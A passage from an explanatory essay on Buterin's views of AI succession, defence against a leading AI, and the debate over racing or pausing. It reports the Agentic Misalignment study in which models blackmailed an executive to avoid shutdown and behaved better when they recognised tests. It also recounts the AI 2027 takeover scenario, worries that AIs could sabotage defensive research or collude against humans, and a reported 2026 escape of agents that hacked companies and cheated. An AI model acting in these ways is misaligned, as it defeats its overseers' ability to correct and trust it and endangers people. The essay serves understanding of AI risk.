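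Machines replaced most working horses, though nobody set out to get rid of them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and lorries did their work more cheaply, and farmers stopped breeding animals they no longer needed. Many of the remaining horses live comfortably and are kept for pleasure, which is close to what Buterin means by pets. The comparison is limited because people, unlike horses, own land and vote.

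The cases give some support to the claim that whoever is surpassed loses the leading position and comes to depend on what the new leader happens to want. They don't show that extinction is the usual result. They also leave out the advantage humans have in designing AI, since monkeys had no say in what humans would be like.

### Evidence on ability

AI has become much more capable since Buterin's 2024 interview. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put the longest horizon at about an hour and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold in two years.

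Time horizons were measured largely on software tasks that a program could score, and the models did worse on the messier ones. Running a country or a company is mostly messy work, so a long time horizon doesn't show that an AI could take it over. But AI had got as far as the Riemann hypothesis by November 2026 in work where a computer can check the answer.

Researchers who follow the same evidence still disagree about what comes next. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Ege Erdil, who is more sceptical of short timelines. Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Both thought that even a chance of around 20% called for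 a serious plan.

### Evidence on independent aims

Evidence that AI might pursue its own survival comes mostly from staged experiments. In the best-known one, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies. Each model ran a fictional firm's email system and had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. It read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and install a replacement with a different goal. It also found emails showing the executive was having an affair.

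Many models tried blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, blackmail almost disappeared, so the models were responding to their situation. Directly telling them not to behave this way reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

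In another version, the replacement would pursue the same goal as the original model. Instrumental convergence gives a model no reason to resist in that case, because its successor would still pursue its goal. Some models resorted to blackmail anyway. They may have acquired something like a preference for their own survival, or they may have been continuing a story the way human writers usually do, but the result for the executive would be the same.

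The researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way out, and had put the compromising emails where the model was bound to read them. Real offices offer more choices and contain more irrelevant information. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the study. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

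That difference makes the improvement in later models harder to interpret. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) recorded almost none of this behaviour, but the model often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. Better training explains part of the change, and a better ability to recognize tests may explain some of the rest.

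Patel writes that current AIs "by and large, seem to be pretty nice", and that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much this reveals about future AIs that greatly outnumber and outthink people. Good behaviour today is evidence that developers can shape an AI's character, which counts against Buterin's claim that nobody knows how. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could disobey and get away with it. The record up to late 2026 supports what Buterin's image implies about AI's ability much better than it supports the idea that AI has a will of its own.

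Buterin is unsure whether superintelligence will arrive before 2040 or AI will turn out to be one more technology, according to *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios ante el avance* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT on a post he made in July. He suggested that the two camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as a severe economic crisis or large-scale threats to security. This is a sensible way to make the dispute testable, but it would miss one of the outcomes he fears. Humans could become pets without any crisis, through a long series of convenient decisions to let the machines handle things.

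### Would displacement be bad?

Buterin ends his 2023 essay by calling humans "the brightest star" in the known universe. When people point out that humans cheat, wage war and wipe out other species, he replies, "compared to what?" Armies take more care to protect civilians than they did 2,000 years ago, though not nearly enough. Meat grown without animals may soon end what he considers the largest moral catastrophe humans are to blame for. By comparison, cats don't refuse to eat mice for moral reasons, and the Sun, which will make the Earth too hot for life in about a billion years, can't consider the harm. Humans are the only things that we know of that sometimes try to care about the good and change their behaviour to serve it. If Earthly life still exists two billion years from now, he expects human inventions to have saved it.

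This argument answers the voluntary human extinction movement well. Buterin mentions the movement, which holds that the Earth would be better off without people. But the argument doesn't settle whether AI should succeed them. Cats and the Sun can't reason about ethics, but an AI might be able to. If it cared about the good more reliably than people do, it would be the brighter star by Buterin's own test, so he needs another reason to prefer humans.

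Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc, doesn't share that preference. He is a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google before starting the company Extropic. Forbes revealed that he was also behind the anonymous account "Beff Jezos", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. Under that name, he and a co-author wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They care that intelligence grows and spreads, whether it runs on cells or chips. This view removes one reason to object to humans disappearing, though it doesn't amount to wishing for it.

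Verdon and Buterin debated in March 2026 on a podcast from the investment firm that Andreessen co-founded. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) presents e/acc as the belief that "progress is the only path forward" and d/acc as the belief that people must accelerate carefully "or risk losing control". The debate also covered autonomous agents and artificial life, but the organizers described the central question as whether anyone can steer acceleration. That question comes before the moral one, because whether AI successors would be a good thing makes little practical difference if nobody can steer.

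The economist Robin Hanson is tolerant of AI successors for another reason. In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023), he argues that much of what people dread about AI would happen without it. Our descendants will eventually be more powerful than we are and have values we would dislike, just as many of our values would have shocked our ancestors. He sees AIs as descendants too, and thinks they mainly bring these changes sooner. His argument is persuasive about values, since few people think the Europeans of 1700 had a right to veto the present, but less so about people alive now. Parents usually die before their children take over, whereas AI could displace billions of people in the middle of their lives.

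Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the method of training an AI by reward. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. But succession could be inevitable without being good, and people could still have reason to delay it, as they do with death.

All these views become much less attractive if the successors feel nothing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, and called it "a Disneyland without children". Nobody yet has a reliable test for whether an AI is conscious, and a civilization that handed itself over to machines without one would risk losing everything of value.

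Buterin would still object if the successors were conscious, good and kind to the remaining humans. He wants a future in which people "retain our freedom and agency", and humans kept as well-treated pets would have neither in the sense he cares about. That is a judgement about what makes a life good, and a reader who would happily live in Banks's Culture can reject it. His stronger objection is that a few hundred people at a few companies could create humanity's successors without asking anyone else. He opposes that kind of power even when the people who hold it mean well.

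## Could defence stop one AI from displacing everyone?

Supporters of polytheistic AI hope that no single AI will ever be strong enough to displace humanity, because any AI that turned on humans would have to face the others. In his 2023 essay, Buterin found the idea interesting but doubted that the balance among AIs would last.

His doubt came from Ethereum, where the computers that maintain the network can run several competing programs so that a fault in one need not bring down the whole. One of these programs, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the network, and its share fell below 45% only because people made a deliberate effort to reduce it. Buterin expected superintelligent AIs to be harder to balance, because an AI that improves itself might gain a lead very quickly and humans would no longer be strong enough to reverse it. He added that even if the AIs stayed in balance, humans would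 still be pets.

### Why a small lead might grow

Buterin gave 80,000 Hours a mathematical version of this worry in 2024. Suppose one AI has a capability of 1.1 and its rival has 1.0. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays exactly 10% ahead. But a more capable AI may also be better at improving itself. Suppose growth is proportional to the square of capability, or x' = x², so that an AI twice as capable improves four times as fast. An AI that starts at x₀ then has a capability of 1/(1/x₀ − t) at time t, and the two AIs draw apart:

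| Time | Rival | Leader | Leader divided by rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

The formula makes the leader infinitely capable just after time 0.9, but shortages of chips and electricity would slow a real machine down before then. The rival always reaches each level of capability about 0.09 time units after the leader, but the leader can do more with that head start as time goes on. A one-month lead might therefore mean little today and be decisive later.

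The model leaves out imitation. Companies hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and train models on the output of rival models, which helps the follower. Nobody knows whether AI progress will follow a curve like x², but growth has sped up. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in its 2025 study. A developer six months behind would have a little over half the leader's time horizon at the old rate and about a third at the new one.

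### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In its darker ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races against China and builds an AI that only appears to be aligned. A later AI, Consensus-1, gains control of the world. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases and sends drones after the survivors.

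Buterin replied that July in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expected superhuman AI later than 2027 but accepted the scenario's timetable for the sake of argument. He objected that the scenario gives only the leading AI enormous powers and leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are, even though it includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. He considered it "very much up for debate" whether the leader could easily eliminate everyone else.

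Buterin first considers engineered diseases. Someone with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects about 15 others if none of them is immune. Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4. Telling people within hours that they are infected, so they can quarantine, might cut it by 3, and simply boosting the airways' immune defences by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, so each case would infect about 15 ÷ 18 = 0.8 other people and the outbreak would shrink. A thousand cases would lead to about 830 new ones, and the tenth round of infection would produce about 160.

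This calculation assumes that the three measures work independently and that nearly everyone has them. If clean air reached only the places where half of all infections happen, it would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. Each case would then infect about two people, so the disease would spread. The calculation also assumes that a designed disease would be no more contagious than measles and that tests would detect it. Buterin wants monitoring that can detect viruses nobody has seen before, but he grants that a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. His figures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones, which also appear in the scenario.

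Buterin therefore aims for deterrence, which falls well short of victory. He argues that an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part. That is plausible for an AI with a lot to lose, but an AI whose lead was growing could wait until the defences no longer mattered. Buterin's own growth argument suggests that this would happen.

Buterin names three conditions for these defences to work:

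- Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control them all.
- Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's defences at once.
- It must not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks the first condition could go either way, depending on choices governments make in the next few years. He is more hopeful about the second than most security experts. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find many bugs, but if everyone had such tools, developers could find the bugs before releasing their software. For the third condition, he wants people to have AIs on their own devices that are loyal to them and warn them of manipulation. Equipping everyone would take too long under the *AI 2027* timetable, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and key company staff.

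The advice he draws from this partly matches standard AI safety thinking. He still supports slowing superintelligence down, working on alignment and making AI companies more transparent. But he thinks hostility to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and racing to beat China both become riskier, because he argues that defence is hopeless precisely in the worlds where one developer gets far ahead.

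In 2023, Buterin doubted that a balance of power among AIs could last. By 2025, he treated its loss as a main source of danger. These views are compatible, since a balance can be fragile and still worth protecting. But the 2025 post doesn't explain how the balance would survive if small leads grow as he described in 2024. Judging by Ethereum, people would have to keep restoring it, which they could do only while they were strong enough.

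### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, shared Buterin's post on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been debated. He agreed with much of it, including the warning about hostility to open source and the point that longer timelines leave more room for defence. He also admitted that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, *AI 2027*. His main objection was that nobody in its darker ending learns to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the loyal assistants on people's devices could not exist. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who would build the defences in time.

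The researcher Abram Demski raised a related objection in the discussion. In the scenario, AIs supply the defensive technology, and all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If an air filter or security tool threatened to block a takeover, those AIs could fail to invent it or could produce a bad version. Demski thought having thousands of AI companies might not help, because they would all train their models with similar methods on similar data.

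Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, replied that this kind of sabotage could expose the AI. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. An obvious omission from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would ever agree on how to interpret the evidence. He compared them with the public, which doesn't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power but can't tell whether its governance is merely imperfect or something worse.

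They also disagreed about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo thought an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one would probably lose. He would feel more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the frontier, but he expected that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson pointed out that building factories and other infrastructure takes years even for a powerful AI, so defenders might have time to catch up.

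Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, raised the possibility that several misaligned superintelligences might collude to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. One commenter suggested that a misaligned AI might get a better deal by siding with humans against the others. Another replied that humans would have no way to check whether such an AI was keeping its word.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, said he had not read Buterin's post but doubted the general hope that defence will keep up. He wrote that chatbots had drawn some users into psychosis, and asked where the AI was that talks people out of it and why nobody had built it beforehand.

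Demski's objection is the most serious of these because giving defenders better AI would not resolve it. It applies least to defences that people install early and can check for themselves. An engineer can measure whether an ultraviolet lamp kills microbes without trusting the AI that helped design it, but a personal AI that judges arguments for its owner is much harder to check. The objection is therefore a reason to start now with simple defences rather than wait for superintelligence to provide clever ones.

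### The evidence from 2026

Computer security is the best test so far because both attackers and defenders already use AI. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

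The network had been hardened, and the testers had not planted a way in. But they had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network during the attack. The result shows what happens when only the attacker has a very strong AI, so it cannot test Buterin's claim, which is about a world where defenders have one too.

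Real attacks have increased as well. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. So the defences mostly exist, but many organizations have not adopted them. This fits Yudkowsky's pessimism about human habits better than it fits the view that attackers must win. Some attackers also use the open models that Buterin wants to keep available, which is awkward for his position.

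The best support for Buterin's optimism comes from software proofs. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single kernel, the core of an operating system. The result is close to the future he described, in which developers remove whole classes of bugs before attackers find them. But the guarantees are narrow. One covers crashes from memory errors in single-threaded test programs, for inputs up to a set size. Proofs also cover only the properties that someone thought to specify.

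Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197*, an issue of his AI newsletter, that the US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which secures communication with mathematics designed to resist quantum computers. He suggested that some AI discoveries could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. In such cases, a lead gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers catch up, which is a good argument against spreading every new capability at once. But that argument depends on the leader using the time to help everyone else.

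There is also some evidence on whether AIs would work together against people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of that name, describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July. According to the review, groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and obtain resources. This is more worrying than most earlier evidence because it happened outside a staged experiment. But these agents came from one company, while Demski and Finnveden fear alliances between the AIs of rival companies, which would be harder to form.

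How far ahead the leaders are matters to every side of this argument. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best public models, and the leading companies had stronger models they had not released. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists major open-weight releases this year from the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot AI. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo, released on 1 December, passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but at a tenth of the cost.

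A gap of some months is small enough to keep Buterin's balance of power possible, but it is also about the size of the lead that Kokotajlo thought would decide the outcome. Publishing weights also doesn't equalize power by itself, because a company with far more chips can run far more copies of its model.

### Should the safest company try to win?

In autumn 2026 the argument turned to what people inside the leading companies should do. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) distinguishes two broad plans. Plan A, Alexander's first choice, is a worldwide pause on AI development, ideally for decades. Plan C is for a world where nobody achieves that pause in time. The companies that take alignment seriously would gain as large a lead as possible, then pause together for as long as it lasted. They would spend the pause working on alignment with help from nearly superintelligent AIs, then release a superintelligence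 they hoped was aligned just before less careful rivals caught up.

Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race can't be stopped. He opposes what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that companies that understand the danger must stop even if others continue, and that their concerned employees should quit. He fears this would do little or nothing to make a worldwide pause more likely, and would leave the race to people who care less about safety.

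Buterin answered in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C works out much the same as the openly nationalist case for beating China, because in both, people who consider themselves good race ahead so that bad people can't. Alexander had earlier praised "asymmetric weapons", such as honest debate, which work better for people who are right. Buterin objects that racing works equally well for anyone, and asks what happens when everyone feels entitled to do it.

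According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin said Plan C assumes it is possible to align a powerful AI, to separate its abilities from its safety, and to keep control of it under the pressure of a race. If several companies adopted the plan, each might treat the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. He also objected that the companies' plans for sharing their gains focus on their own countries and give people elsewhere no legally binding claim.

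One of Buterin's alternatives is a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions, so that no single company or government could easily take control of all of them. This would not make the model safe, and the countries holding the pieces would have to agree on when to run it, much like the three bodies in his soft pause. He also sympathizes with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere. For workers who think their company is too dangerous, he presents SURA as one option. Others are to leave quietly or move to work that purely benefits society.

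Alexander replied with analogies, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length. He thinks countries should try hard to avoid war, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would welcome a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons but would not want one country to disarm alone. He argues that if a bargain fails, the next step should not be to pressure the better side into giving up.

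Ben Pace, who has long helped run LessWrong, thinks these comparisons leave out the danger that the better side creates. He imagines a drug cartel preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second militia planning to seize power first and then restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartel would still arrest the militia. Pace's comparison fits AI better if a misaligned superintelligence would be equally deadly whoever built it, while Alexander's fits better if the builder's care makes a large difference to the result. They disagree more about how much a careful company can improve the odds than about ethics.

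In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Alexander that a global pause is the best plan but will probably not happen, and that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. He thinks moderate forms of SURA could help even then, because people who quit and explain why might warn the public without ruining the careful companies' chances.

Plan C also requires the leading AI company to have time before its rivals catch up. Alexander's examples are leads of two and six months. The LessWrong writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. Near-superintelligent AIs might do a great deal of research in a month, but the people in charge would have to trust the results. Demski's objection to Buterin's defences applies here too, because an AI that could sabotage an air filter could also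 sabotage the research meant to align it.

AI companies have options between racing and stopping for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that one company stop its capability research and move the staff to alignment and products, then resume training if its rivals do not follow. A company can define such a pause to suit its own teams without first negotiating the terms with everyone else. But it is hard to decide when the attempt has failed, and a company with less than a month's lead could be behind by the time it decided.
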